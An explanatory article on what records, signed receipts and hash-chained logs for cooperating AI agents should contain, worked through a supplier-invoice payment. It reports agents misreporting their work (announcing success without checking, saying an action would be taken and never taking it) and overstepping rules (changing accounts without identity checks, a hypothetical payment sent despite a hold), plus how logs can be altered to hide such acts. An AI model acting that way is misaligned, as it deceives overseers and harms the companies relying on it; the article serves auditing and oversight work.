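# Records and receipts for the actions of AI agents that work together: what they should contain

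## What a record of an agent's action is for

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as search, program code or payments, to complete a task. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of an agent as a computational entity that perceives its environment and acts to achieve goals, and it dates autonomous software agents to the 1990s. Early agents mostly followed scripted rules on narrow jobs. Since 2023, developers have built agents on large language models, which can plan and carry out long tasks with many steps.

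A language model only produces text, so other software has to read that text, run the requested tool and return the result to the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) calls all the code that runs between model calls the harness. The harness matters for record-keeping because every tool call passes through it, whereas the model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

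Larger tasks often go to several agents. An orchestrating agent breaks the task into parts and gives each part to another agent with a narrower role; Raza and colleagues mention planners, coders and analysts. The receiving agent gets a task and some of the available information. It works in its own context, which is the text the model can see when it answers. Information that the orchestrator did not pass on is missing from that context. A handoff is the transfer of unfinished work, and of responsibility for it, from one agent or person to another.

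Suppose a company uses a group of AI agents to handle its supplier invoices. One agent compares each invoice with the original order, a second looks up the supplier's bank details, and a third makes the payment. The second agent finds that a supplier changed its account last week. Company rules say that someone must phone the supplier before any money goes to a new account. The payment agent has this information about the change only if the second agent included it in the handoff. An auditor who asks about the payment six months later must rely on the same handoff text or on whatever the harness logged with it.

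### Traces, audit trails and receipts

A trace is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results from one run of an agent. It can be very long, and it doesn't necessarily show who was responsible for anything.

An audit trail is the ordered set of records an organisation keeps so that someone can later reconstruct and judge what happened. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical decisions to their owners and approvals. That definition covers a model's whole life, from training to daily operation, but linking a technical event to a responsible person is just as necessary for a single payment.

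A receipt is a self-contained record of one proposal, action or handoff, which a reader can check separately from the rest of the log. The word does not yet have a settled meaning. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) uses it for a signed statement that a particular agent attempted a particular action at a particular time, with the policy decision and the result. In *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a receipt records the decision to allow or refuse access to a tool. A narrower technical sense comes from supply-chain work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Under the IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2026), published as RFC 9943, a party registers a signed statement with a log service, which then issues a receipt. An earlier draft, the IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2024), defined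 that receipt as cryptographic proof that the log includes the statement. So a company that says it holds a receipt for a payment might mean that the payment went out, that a policy allowed it, or only that a log accepted some statement about it.

Three more terms recur in this literature. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data change. A digital signature is a value computed from a record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that record. Provenance is the account of where something came from and what happened to it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents the provenance of an agent run as a graph that connects documents, tool results and claims to the steps that produced or used them.

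The reason to hash and sign records is that the operator whose conduct is in question usually writes the ordinary logs and can also change them. Sahu calls such a record "evidence of intent, not evidence of fact". Hashes and signatures make later changes detectable, but they do not ensure that the record was true in the first place. Partly for that reason, Sahu's design has the software that enforces the rules on the agent sign the record, and the agent holds no key.

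### Proposal, decision, action and outcome

The log line "payment, £4,200, success" covers four separate facts. An agent proposed to pay a certain sum into a certain account. A person or a policy allowed it, perhaps on conditions. The harness sent an instruction to the bank. The money then either arrived or did not. Any of the first three steps can happen without the next.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, have the best evidence that these facts come apart in practice. They split human approval into two obligations. "Refusal safety" forbids any denied effect after the decision, including one that the agent later reverses. "Bounded authorization completeness" requires the agent to finish, within a fixed horizon, every approved action that is still feasible and whose conditions still hold. At any moment the outstanding work is

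pending actions = actions authorised by the latest decision − actions confirmed complete

where the confirmation comes from the business system itself, for instance the order database. The agent's closing message does not count.

The researchers gave three models 100 cases each in a simulated shop and ran every case twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. No model carried out a rejected action, but the models left seven of the 300 approved cases unfinished. In one, the agent cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the customer had already approved. Another is harder to call a fault, because the agent stopped to disclose a price difference and ask for consent again.

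The software around the models lost far more. In CrewAI, a framework for running agents, certain paused workflows kept the recorded approval but never rescheduled the approved step, so 336 of 672 approved actions did not take place. That figure comes from one scheduling fault repeated across a grid of tests built from 42 proposals, so it does not mean that half of all approvals would be lost in ordinary use. It does show that an approval can be on record when the action never took place.

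The opposite error occurred in n8n, a platform for automated workflows. Of 59 public workflows in which Deng and colleagues could compare the two answers, four went ahead after the reviewer chose Reject. Three never checked the reviewer's answer; one sent a customer reply, one queued a video and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path correctly but then wrote the status "Approved". The researchers picked cases where they expected trouble and say their counts are not estimates of how common such failures are in deployment.

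An approval can also become invalid before the action is carried out. In one banking test, the reviewer approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then settled, and the condition no longer held. The transfer still went through in all four approved runs with each of the three models. A log that read "approved, executed, success" would have been accurate but would not have shown the breach, because it omitted the condition attached to the approval.

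Some designs already distinguish an agent's proposal from the decision on it. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes an orchestrating agent that accepts or refuses each proposal from its sub-agents and makes exactly one log entry per decision. For a refusal, the entry identifies the rule that the change would have broken. For an acceptance, it contains the new shared state and a proof that every rule still holds. Dembowski (2026), in *AgentLedger PoB*, proposes a "denied" receipt, which the software writes before any attempt at the action. A log of actions alone would have no entry for a blocked payment, so a reviewer could not tell it from a payment that no agent had proposed.

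Existing logs seem to fall well short of this. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that used a program to check stored agent runs against rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Nobody can test a rule such as "no payment without an earlier approval" against such logs, so the program could do little more than flag types of action that looked risky.

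### The next agent and the later reviewer

Two readers use these records, and a record that suits one may be nearly useless to the other.

The next agent needs a short text it can act on, covering what to do, what is already settled, what is still open and who must settle it. In the invoice case, that might be a single sentence: "Pay £4,200 to the new account once accounts has phoned the supplier; no one has phoned yet." The text should be short because it shares the model's context with instructions, tool results and other material, and the harness condenses older material when the context grows too large. A full trace would also contain the fact about the phone call, but the agent would have to find it among dozens of steps.

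The later reviewer has to judge an action that the agent has already taken, and may have no reason to trust whoever supplies the record. Sahu asks what the agent did, under whose authority, and whether a person who distrusts the provider can check the answer. Shah and Kathrotia also ask why the agent took the action, which input caused it and, after a failure, whether the recovery restored a safe state. The trade publication TechTarget gives the example of hiring, where a recruiter may make the final call after seeing only the software's summary and score. It argues that the record should therefore include the evidence available at the time, the uncertainty the system reported, what the recruiter saw and who owned the decision. The article argues from practice and offers no measurements, but its point about recording what the approver saw is sound, because a manager who approves a payment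 from a two-line summary has not reviewed the bank details behind it.

The reviewer also needs a distinction that Wang and colleagues draw between what influenced a step and what supported it. Suppose the payment agent's memory held a false note that the supplier had confirmed the new account. The note caused the payment but did not justify it. To find the fault, the reviewer must know both that the note was there and that no evidence supported it. When the payment agent is deciding whether to pay, what matters is the missing evidence.

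Privacy makes the two kinds of record differ even more. Sahu advises that receipts carry identifiers, decisions and hashes instead of the underlying content, because receipts are kept for years and shared with outside auditors. But a payment agent cannot use a hash of the bank details to make a payment. Clear written instructions would not be enough for an auditor either, because the auditor would have no way to check them. Shah and Kathrotia propose writing a small record at each transfer, about half a kilobyte on average in their test software, with pointers to the full text in a separate store that the agent cannot alter.

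Both readers need to know who had to act next. In the CrewAI failure, the approval and the business data survived, but the obligation to return to the approved step disappeared. An agent resuming the work from those records would have seen the approval but no task to carry out, and a reviewer would not have been able to tell who had failed to act.

### When the result is right and the check is missing

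Suppose the payment agent does not wait for the phone call, but the supplier's change of account was genuine. The right sum still reaches the right party, and the bank statement is identical to the one a careful agent would have produced. Only a record of whether the agent made the check distinguishes the two runs. The difference matters to the company because an agent that skips the check could send money to a fraudster who requests a change of account.

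*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a similar run from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. A customer with seven flight reservations asked an agent to find clashes and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the correct two, the database recorded the refunds, and the benchmark gave full marks. But the agent announced success without fetching the reservations again to confirm the cancellations, although tool calls can fail silently. Calling this re-check "required" is a slight stretch, because it came from a plan that the researchers' language-model tool derived from the task. The paper's data also include seven clearer breaches, in which the model o4-mini changed a customer's account without the identity check that the rules demanded.

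Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect benchmark score, 48 broke at least one procedural rule, though the most frequent violation across that model's runs, messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, harms no one. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) applied a different test to three other models on the related τ-bench and found that between 27% (GPT-5) and 78% (Mistral-Large-3, on airline tasks) of successful runs included a violation. Their count includes false statements to customers as well as broken rules. A language model judged the runs. The researchers then read all 131 airline cases it flagged and agreed with about 94% to 95% of them, but this check could not detect violations the model had missed.

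Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the percentages probably do not carry over. But one pattern in Cao and colleagues' data is still relevant to record-keeping. After a customer had confirmed an action, GPT-5 repeatedly said it would take the action and then never issued the tool call. An agent's own account of an action is only a claim, so a reviewer needs something else to check it against.

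### The kinds of evidence, and their age

Evidence on what a record should hold includes formats published by engineers and formal results on what signatures can establish. Researchers have run controlled experiments on what agents lose or keep in a handoff, and have tested whether reviewers can find the faulty step in a trace. Hospitals have run trials of structured handovers between staff. The rest of the evidence comes from incident reports and the law on keeping logs.

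Most of the work on agents is very recent. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do, of which 24 date from 2026 and only five from before 2023. Seventeen were preprints that had not passed peer review, and these cluster in the areas closest to record-keeping, such as enforcing rules at run time and monitoring agents. The survey found little reporting of tamper-evident traces and no benchmark that tests the whole chain of provenance. Wang and colleagues collected the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed existing work.

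The formats are also recent: those of Sahu, Farley and Dembowski are all Internet-Drafts from 2026. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress. RFC 9943 is further along, as a Proposed Standard, but it covers supply chains in general. The studies by Deng and colleagues and by Shah and Kathrotia are also preprints, and their tests used simulated business systems or deliberately planted faults, not live company accounts.

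## What existing record formats contain

Engineers proposed many formats for agents' records in 2026. Sahu lists seven other Internet-Drafts for signing such records or linking them in order, all in versions dated between March and August. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026) specifies a general log for autonomous agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz's *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026) describes how separate parties could each keep records that an auditor can later join up. Shahid, Suttie and Black's *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) starts instead from the problem of how people and agents pass work to each other and review it.

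None of these formats is a standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF lists the drafts by Farley, by Sharif, and by Kühlewind and Birkholz as individual submissions, so no working group has adopted them. Sharif's draft gives its intended status as "Standards Track", but that is the author's aim, not an IETF decision. CHAP is a public draft, version 0.2, from the company Brightbeam AI.

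The drafts also change quickly. Farley's August version has a field for evidence and a way to mark an action as waiting for approval, both of which the June version lacked. Marques's *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* had reached version 07 by July. According to Sahu, Marques adapts Farley's format for regulatory use and requires each record to link to the one before it, which Farley leaves optional. The link protects the order of the records but adds no information about evidence or doubt.

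The table shows whether the signed formats record who did what and whether a policy allowed it, but leave evidence, doubt and ownership to free-form fields. A dash means that a format has no general field for the item, though a free-form part of the record might still hold it. The entries for Sharif and for Kühlewind and Birkholz cover what applies across all their record types.

| Format | Identity and authority | Proposal | Evidence | Confidence | Named uncertainties | Blockers | Next-step owner | Outcome |
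|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu, version 00 (August 2026) | Signer's key; agent and user names optional | Kind of action, plus free-form "params" | – | – | – | – | – | "Success", true or false |
| Farley, version 03 (August 2026) | Issuer's key; agent's trust tier and hash of the policy optional | Name of the tool | Optional list with kind, state, source and date | – | "Unverified" or "stale", for a kind of evidence | "Deny" or "require approval", with optional reason code | – | Separate receipt after the tool has run |
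| Sharif, version 01 (August 2026) | Agent, version and trust level | Type of action and its details; original action kept after a human override | Optional hashes of input and output; optional sanctions check | Optional risk score, which is not the same thing | – | "Denied", with optional reason codes | "Escalated"; no general field for the recipient | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
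| Kühlewind and Birkholz, version 01 (September 2026) | Acting party, the party it acts for, and changes in authorisation | User's prompts and approvals; agent's decisions | Optional proof of a record's origin | – | – | – | Delegation records | The service's own record |
| Shahid and colleagues, CHAP 0.2 (June 2026) | Participant, role and permissions; policy references | Draft or other work product | Citations, in any form | Optional number from the model | Category of abstention; typed question | Part of a handoff, but free text in the sample | Assignee, escalation target or receiver | Task state and review decision |

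### Permission and performance

Sahu's receipt has seven required fields: an identifier for the step, the kind of action, params, whether the action succeeded, the time, the signer's public key and the signature. The params field can hold any data. A company could put its evidence and blockers there, but the format does not require them, and two companies would probably record them differently.

The params field also holds the permission. In one of Sahu's test examples, an agent wants to publish a software package. In the first receipt, params contains the rule that applies and the level of control, "approve". Twelve seconds later, a second receipt records that a user called Alice approved. Both receipts have success set to true, but this refers to the decision step, and neither receipt shows that the agent published the package.

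Adding a separate top-level field for blockers would not help much, because the receipt's own signature would not protect it. Sahu allows extra fields, but verifying software must leave unfamiliar ones out of the text it checks against the signature.

Farley separates decisions from actions more strictly. The decision has its own field with four possible values: allow, deny, limit the rate, or require approval. An "allow" receipt shows only that the policy permitted the action, and Farley forbids verifying software from treating it as evidence that the tool ran. A second receipt, written after the tool returns, covers the result. A company that used both receipts might spot the kind of failure that Deng and colleagues found in CrewAI, where the approval survived but the action never happened. The format has no field for the person who must give a required approval, so the receipt for a stalled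 payment would not show whose approval it was waiting for.

Sharif deals with the same problem by requiring each record to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. Sharif added this field in August because a log written entirely afterwards could satisfy the earlier version and still give no evidence that a policy check had stopped anything. Refused and escalated decisions now need a record from before the action. "Success" means that the agent had permission to go ahead if the record was written before the action, and that the action worked if it was written afterwards, so a reader has to check the timing field as well.

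Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each party write its own record. The user's software records the request and any approvals, the agent records its decisions and delegations, and the outside service records what it did. Shared identifiers are passed along with the work to link these records. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight and receives a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user's own agent, a travel agency's agent and an airline's agent all handled the booking. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which agent was at fault or whom to ask for a refund.

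Kühlewind and Birkholz designed their record format for reviewers who audit events afterward. They leave the use of records during a run out of scope.

### Where the signed formats do record evidence

The guess about free-form fields is wrong for Farley's August version, which has an optional list of evidence. Farley added the list after Seydou Diaby of UseTruth pointed out that a receipt showed which decision someone made but not what the decision was based on. Each entry has a kind, such as provenance, identity, consent or freshness, and one of five states: satisfied, unverified, stale, failed or not applicable. An entry must also give a source and may include a date.

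For a supplier's invoice, one entry could mark provenance as satisfied and point to the delivery note, and another could mark identity as unverified and point to the new bank details. These entries are more useful than a bare "allow", and a program can search them for every payment that went ahead with unverified evidence, which it cannot reliably do with free text.

The entries still lack three things. They refer to kinds of evidence, not particular claims, so "identity: unverified" could concern the agent, the supplier or the owner of the bank account. They don't identify who should do the checking. And the list can contain only states, references, hashes and dates, so the next agent would have to open the delivery note elsewhere to learn what it covers.

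Farley also states plainly that an entry proves little by itself, because the party that signs the receipt also writes the evidence list and can name any authority as the source. An independent source can sign its own claim, but that signature covers only the claim, not the decision that relies on it. For example, a bank's signed confirmation that an account exists could appear in receipts for many different payments, so the reader must still judge whether it is relevant to the payment in question.

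Farley has a separate receipt for spending. It records the sum, the currency, the decision and, optionally, how much of the budget is already used. It deliberately leaves out the agent's identity and the chain of delegation to protect the buyer's privacy. For an invoice of €18,400, the receipt could show that the sum was within the limit, but it would not help anyone find out who had to phone the supplier.

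Sharif's format has one unusually specific field for evidence, which records the result of a sanctions check along with the provider, the time and the version of the list. A reviewer could repeat that check, or at least see exactly what was checked. A record should describe a phone call to a supplier in the same detail, but the general fields have nothing equivalent. The optional risk score is much vaguer. The agent rates its own action from 0 to 1, and the format defines only the two ends of the scale. The score is also easy to mistake for confidence, but an agent can be quite sure of its facts and still rate a large payment as risky.

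So the guess is right about Sahu, and right about ownership in Farley. On evidence, Farley goes well beyond the guess, and Sharif goes partly beyond it.

### Traces, provenance and messages between agents

Some broader specifications record how pieces of work connect. W3C PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes the history of data through entities such as documents, activities such as a payment run, and the people, organisations or programs responsible for them, which it calls agents. PROV-AGENT, which Souza and colleagues published in 2025, extends PROV to AI agents and records a model's prompts and tool calls in the same history as the data they use. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for following a request through many pieces of software. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to details such as the model, tool and number of tokens used.

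These formats are good ways to reconstruct a run. Wang and colleagues draw on PROV and OpenTelemetry, and separate a source's influence on a claim from its support for that claim. They define one relation for a source that supports a claim and another for a source that invalidates it. If content passed from a source into a claim but no one recorded whether the source supports the claim, they mark the link only as a "candidate". They call a claim that derives from a source but isn't supported by it an "attributable hallucination".

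The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) carries work between agents built by different companies. An agent publishes a card that lists its skills, and other agents can then send it tasks and messages. A2A has reached version 1.0, but not all software has caught up. CHAP has one A2A adapter for version 1.0 and another for 0.3.0. Shahid and colleagues argue that A2A lets agents delegate work but does not define how a person approves, rejects or escalates it. The IETF's *Agent-Human Interaction* (2026), an early discussion draft that reuses some of A2A's concepts, makes a similar criticism. It says that people reply late, reply twice, correct themselves or pass the work to someone else, and that a single task status obscures who was responsible.

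### Abstention, escalation and handoff in CHAP

CHAP covers more of this than any of the signed formats. People and agents share a workspace, where software called the Coordinator checks each message against the workspace's rules and logs those it accepts. A small core handles participants and tasks. Optional modules, which Shahid and colleagues call profiles, add review, handoffs, signatures and other functions.

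An agent abstains when it formally declines to decide, and it gives a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or the limit of its authority. Shahid and colleagues want readers to be able to tell an abstention from a crash, a timeout or a low-confidence answer. The log can also show patterns, such as an agent that often abstains for lack of evidence and may need another tool or a clearer policy.

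Abstention alone would leave no one responsible for the work. In CHAP's example, the Coordinator records the abstention and opens an escalation, which sends the question to a suitable person or group. For an invoice with doubtful bank details, the category might be insufficient evidence and the recipient the accounts team. The escalation makes someone responsible for resolving the doubt, which Farley's "unverified" does not do.

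The "whisper" is a narrower tool for an agent that can continue once it has an answer. The agent sends a question with a fixed set of possible answers, a deadline and a default. In one example, an employee asks about parental leave after an adoption, and the policy does not cover the case. The agent asks the HR team whether the ordinary rules apply. If no one replies in time, the answer defaults to "needs case-by-case". A whisper is a nearly complete record of an uncertainty, because it contains the open question, the people who can settle it and what happens if they don't. The default has to be safe, because a default of "pay" would trigger a payment whenever someone missed the message.

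In CHAP, the sender proposes a handoff with a summary of each task, its current status, the next action, the blockers and any policy limits. The Coordinator reassigns the tasks only after the receiver accepts.

The sample handoff is less careful than the description. A support lead ending a night shift passes three tickets to colleagues in Europe and describes their status in a single free-text note. One ticket is waiting for the customer, and another is with the legal team. The third has a draft reply that quotes an outdated shipping policy, and the note warns against approving it as it stands. That warning is a blocker, but software cannot reliably enforce it when it is written as free text. The sample code also checks for acceptance by the European shift as a whole rather than by a named person, so everyone on that shift could easily assume that someone else had the ticket.

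CHAP is better at keeping a proposal next to the decision that changed it. When a reviewer edits an agent's work, the record includes the original, the exact changes and the reason. An optional flag shows whether the reviewer reworded the same decision or replaced it, since both kinds of edit would otherwise look the same in the log. In one example, a partner at a law firm raises a liability cap from 12 to 24 months' fees, and the flag marks this as a different decision.

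CHAP offers less on evidence and confidence. A work product can include citations, but Shahid and colleagues deliberately leave it to each company to distinguish evidence from inference or assumption. They treat confidence as a number the model reports and don't claim that 0.8 from one model means the same as 0.8 from another. Yet their example review policy relies on that number. When an agent is in normal production use and the task isn't marked as critical, work with confidence below 0.70 gets a full review, work below 0.85 gets a spot check, and anything higher can skip review or be sampled for it. A company that copied those thresholds without first checking its own model's numbers wouldn't know how many errors it was letting through.

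CHAP's advantage over the signed formats is in its design, and there are no trial results yet. The workplace cases in the paper are illustrations, and Shahid and colleagues list comparative studies and an independent implementation as future work.

### A complete record for one invoice

The record below is an example, and its names, numbers and rules are invented. A company has received an invoice for €18,400 from a supplier, Norvik Packaging. The delivery note matches the invoice, but the supplier's bank details changed three days ago and nobody has phoned to confirm them.

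| Field | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Record | Proposal 1 for invoice 2231, 17 September 2026, 10:42 |
| Recorder | The payment system's harness, which also logged the tool results; the agent supplied the confidence, uncertainty and alternatives |
| Agent and authority | Invoice-checking agent, version 3.2, acting for the accounts department. It may propose payments but may not release them. |
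| Proposal | Pay €18,400.00 to Norvik Packaging by 25 September, into the account ending 7702 |
| Evidence that the company owes the money | Invoice 2231, page 1: 400 crates at €46. Purchase order 5580, version 2, line 1: same quantity and price. Delivery note 8814, signed 9 September: 400 crates received. |
| Evidence about the bank account | Supplier file, change of 14 September, 16:05: account ending 3310 replaced by account ending 7702 after an emailed request. This shows that the details changed, not that Norvik asked for the change. |
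| Stated confidence | 0.97 that the company owes €18,400 (the model's own estimate, with no calibration data). No figure for the ownership of the account, because no check has tested it. |
| Named uncertainty | Does the account ending 7702 belong to Norvik? A call to the number in the signed supply contract would settle it. The number in the email would not do. |
| Checks run | Price, quantity, delivery, and a search for an earlier payment of the same invoice. No problems found. |
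| Checks not run | Phone call to Norvik: the agent has no telephone. Match between account name and number: the company's bank connection does not offer it. |
| Alternatives rejected | Pay the old account: it may be closed, and the supplier file no longer lists it. Send one euro as a test: this would show that the account exists, not who owns it. Refuse the invoice: the goods arrived and the price is right. |
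| Policy decision | Hold for approval under payment rule 7: no payment to an account changed in the past 30 days without confirmation by phone |
| Blocker | No phone confirmation. The payment agent must not release the money until the log contains the number dialled, the time, the name of the person who answered and that person's confirmation of the account. |
| Owner of the blocker | Marta Ruiz, accounts payable, by 15:00 on 18 September |
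| Next step and owner | Ruiz phones Norvik. If Norvik confirms the account, she decides whether to approve the payment, and the payment agent releases it only if she does. |
| Fallback | If Norvik has not confirmed by noon on 23 September, the payment stays on hold and Jonas Weber, the finance manager, asks Norvik for more time through the contact in the contract. If Norvik denies the change, Weber freezes the supplier file and reports suspected fraud. No reply never counts as approval. |
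| Receiver's acceptance | Ruiz accepted the phone call at 11:05 on 17 September. The payment agent acknowledged the hold at 11:06. Neither entry approves the payment. |
| Outcome | No money sent as of 11:06 on 17 September. Blocker open. |

The two confidence entries matter most here. A single confidence figure of 0.97 for "pay this invoice" would have been easy to produce, because almost everything about the invoice is in order. Under the example policy of Shahid and colleagues, that figure could have let the payment skip review. The only doubt is about who owns the account, and readers can see that doubt only if the record keeps the ownership claim separate.

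Each existing format would hold a different part of this record. In CHAP, the agent could propose a handoff to Ruiz with the phone call as the next action, and her acceptance would go into the log. Farley's access receipt could record "require approval" and mark the identity evidence as unverified, but it could not include the account number, because Farley bars tool arguments from receipts. Sahu's params field could hold the whole record, but following Sahu's privacy advice would mean replacing most of the details with identifiers and hashes. In a signed system, Ruiz's acceptance would need its own record, linked to the original, because adding to a signed text invalidates the signature.

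Who fills in each field also matters. The harness can supply the time, the tool results, the policy decision and the bank's eventual response without relying on the agent's account. The agent has to write the alternatives and its reasons. A reviewer can judge whether those reasons make sense but cannot confirm from the record that they shaped the decision. Wherever possible, software should list the checks that were not run, because an agent that forgot to arrange the phone call would probably forget to list it too. A program can compare the checks that the payment rules require with those in the log.

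## What signatures and hash chains can prove

Comparing the required checks with the logged ones is useful only if nobody has altered the log since the harness wrote it. A hash chain makes such alterations detectable because every record after the first contains a hash of the record before it. The recording software also signs each record as it writes it.

### A chain of three records

Sahu's construction is short enough to work through in full, using three records about the invoice from Norvik Packaging, each on its own line of a text file. Record 1 is a hold on the payment until someone has phoned the supplier. Record 2 is a statement that Marta Ruiz phoned and nobody answered. Record 3 is a statement that the payment agent sent the €18,400 anyway.

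To make record 1, the software writes the signed fields in a fixed order without spaces, so the same data always produce the same bytes. It signs those bytes with its secret key. Then it writes line 1, which contains the fields, the matching public key and the signature.

For record 2, the software takes line 1 exactly as it stands in the file, signature included, and computes its hash with SHA-256, a standard hash function. It adds the result to record 2 as a field called prev_hash, and it signs record 2 with that field in it. Record 3 gets the hash of line 2 in the same way:

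prev_hash of record 2 = SHA-256(line 1)

prev_hash of record 3 = SHA-256(line 2)

Line 2 already contains the hash of line 1, so the signature on record 3 commits the signer to both earlier lines as well.

An auditor needs only the file and the signer's public key, and can work offline. For each line, the auditor checks the signature, computes the hash of the line above, and compares it with prev_hash. The auditor must get the public key from somewhere other than the log. Otherwise a forger could write a new chain with a new key, and both checks would pass.

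Now suppose that someone at the company wants to hide the improper payment and changes "no answer" in record 2 to "Norvik confirmed the account". The signature on record 2 no longer matches its fields. The hash of line 2 has changed too, so it no longer equals the prev_hash in record 3. The auditor finds a bad signature at line 2 and a broken link at line 3. Other changes give different results:

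| Change | Signature on record 2 | Link from record 3 to the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without the key edits a signed field in record 2 | Fails | Fails |
| Someone without the key edits an extra, unsigned field in record 2 | Passes | Fails |
| Someone deletes record 2 | Nothing to check | Fails |
| The key holder edits record 2 and signs it again | Passes | Fails |
| The key holder edits record 2, then rewrites and signs record 3 to match | Passes | Passes |

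The hash covers the whole line, so even an unsigned field has some protection, but only once another record follows it. If the key holder rewrites everything from the edited record onwards, every check still passes. Only someone who kept an earlier copy of the chain, or of its latest hash, could detect the change.

Hashing the line exactly as transmitted avoids a common source of false alarms. Sahu's records use JSON, a text format in which the same data can be written in many ways. For example, one program may write 18400 where another writes 18400.0, or put the date first where another puts it last. The related drafts that Sahu compares hash a reformatted version of the previous record, so two programs that reformat it differently get different hashes from the same data. The auditor then has to work out whether someone tampered with the log or the programs formatted the record differently.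 Under Sahu's rule, the auditor hashes the bytes in the file without reformatting them.

The rule settles the question only for the links. To check a signature, the auditor's software still has to rebuild the signed text from the fields, and different programs can produce different text, especially for decimals. Sahu advises writing amounts as whole numbers of the smallest unit, so €18,400.00 becomes 1840000 cents. Because the links are hashes of exact bytes, a database that added a single space to each line would break every link without changing any facts, so the company has to archive the original file.

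### Gaps that a valid chain can hide

A log can pass all these checks and still be incomplete or false. If the payment agent made a second payment that the software never recorded, the three existing lines would be unchanged and would still verify.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that more signing cannot reveal actions left out of a log. In one possible history, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same result for both. "Every email had approval" is true of the first history and false of the second, so the rule cannot safely confirm it. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the submitted entries don't help, because the agent never submitted an entry for the third email. By contrast,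 one email is enough to disprove the claim if the approval log is complete and contains no approval for it.

Someone can also delete records from the end. Each link points backwards, so nothing in record 2 shows that record 3 existed. Deleting record 3 would leave two valid records and no trace of the payment.

A record with a valid signature can still be false. The signer may lie, or may be honest but have received wrong information. An attacker who takes over the signing software can use it to sign anything, and an attacker with the key can invent events or rewrite old ones.

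The time in each record comes from the signer's own clock, and whoever controls the machine can set that clock back. A timestamping service can help by signing a hash of the record together with the time it received the hash. This signature shows that the record existed by then, so nobody can write the record next week and backdate it, but it doesn't show when Ruiz made her call.

When several agents write to one chain, an auditor can find a break even though nobody tampered with it. If two agents both read line 3 and each add a record with that line's hash, both records are valid on their own, but the prev_hash of whichever comes second in the file won't match the line directly above. Sahu's solution is to keep one log per signer and have the auditor combine them later. That leaves the order of events across logs uncertain, because each signer has its own clock. In *Provably Auditable and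 Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, only the orchestrating agent may write to the log, so its decisions fall into a single order. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across agents.

### Recording the intention first

If the software records each payment only after making it, a crash between the two steps also leaves the payment out of the log. When the agent restarts, it may make the same payment again.

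Writing two records solves most of this problem. The software records that it is about to pay, sends the instruction to the bank, and then records the outcome. If it crashes partway through, the log contains an intention without an outcome, so a reader knows which payment to check. The log doesn't show whether the crash came before or after the payment, so someone has to ask the bank before trying again.

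The order only helps if the software refuses to act until it has safely stored the first record. It should write that record to disk, because a crash during the action would erase a record held only in memory. In *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a design for confining coding agents, a failure to write the first record blocks the operation, while a failure to write the final one raises an alarm but cannot undo the effect. Since anyone can remove records from the end of a chain, an intention without an outcome may also mean that someone removed the outcome.

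### An outside witness

The easiest defence against someone cutting or rewriting records is to regularly give someone else the number of records and the hash of the latest one. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about Brian Kuan's open-source logging package, describes this arrangement. If they stored "3 records" and the hash of line 3, they can detect a file cut to two records because it is too short, and a rewritten file of three records because its hash is different.

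The data are tiny, so the main difficulty is finding a witness the auditor trusts. A witness run by the company protects it from its own staff but gives a customer no reason to believe the log. Kuan plans to fund his work by selling a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but it holds regardless. Sahu leaves the witness out of the basic format because some of the devices the format is meant for have no network connection. A later version may define a signed summary with the record count and latest hash.

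Someone can still delete or rewrite records added since the last report to the witness, so hourly reports leave up to an hour of records unprotected. The reports also can't reveal actions that nobody recorded.

### Merkle trees and transparency logs

With a plain chain, an auditor who wants to check one record against the witness's hash needs every line from that record to the latest one. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. For four records A, B, C and D:

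left = H(H(A), H(B))

right = H(H(C), H(D))

root = H(left, right)

To prove that C is in the tree, the company supplies C, the hash of D and the left hash. The auditor hashes C, combines it with the hash of D, combines the result with the left hash, and compares the outcome with the published root. This check, called an inclusion proof, doesn't require the auditor to see any other record. The number of hashes supplied grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so a proof for a tree of about a million records needs only 20.

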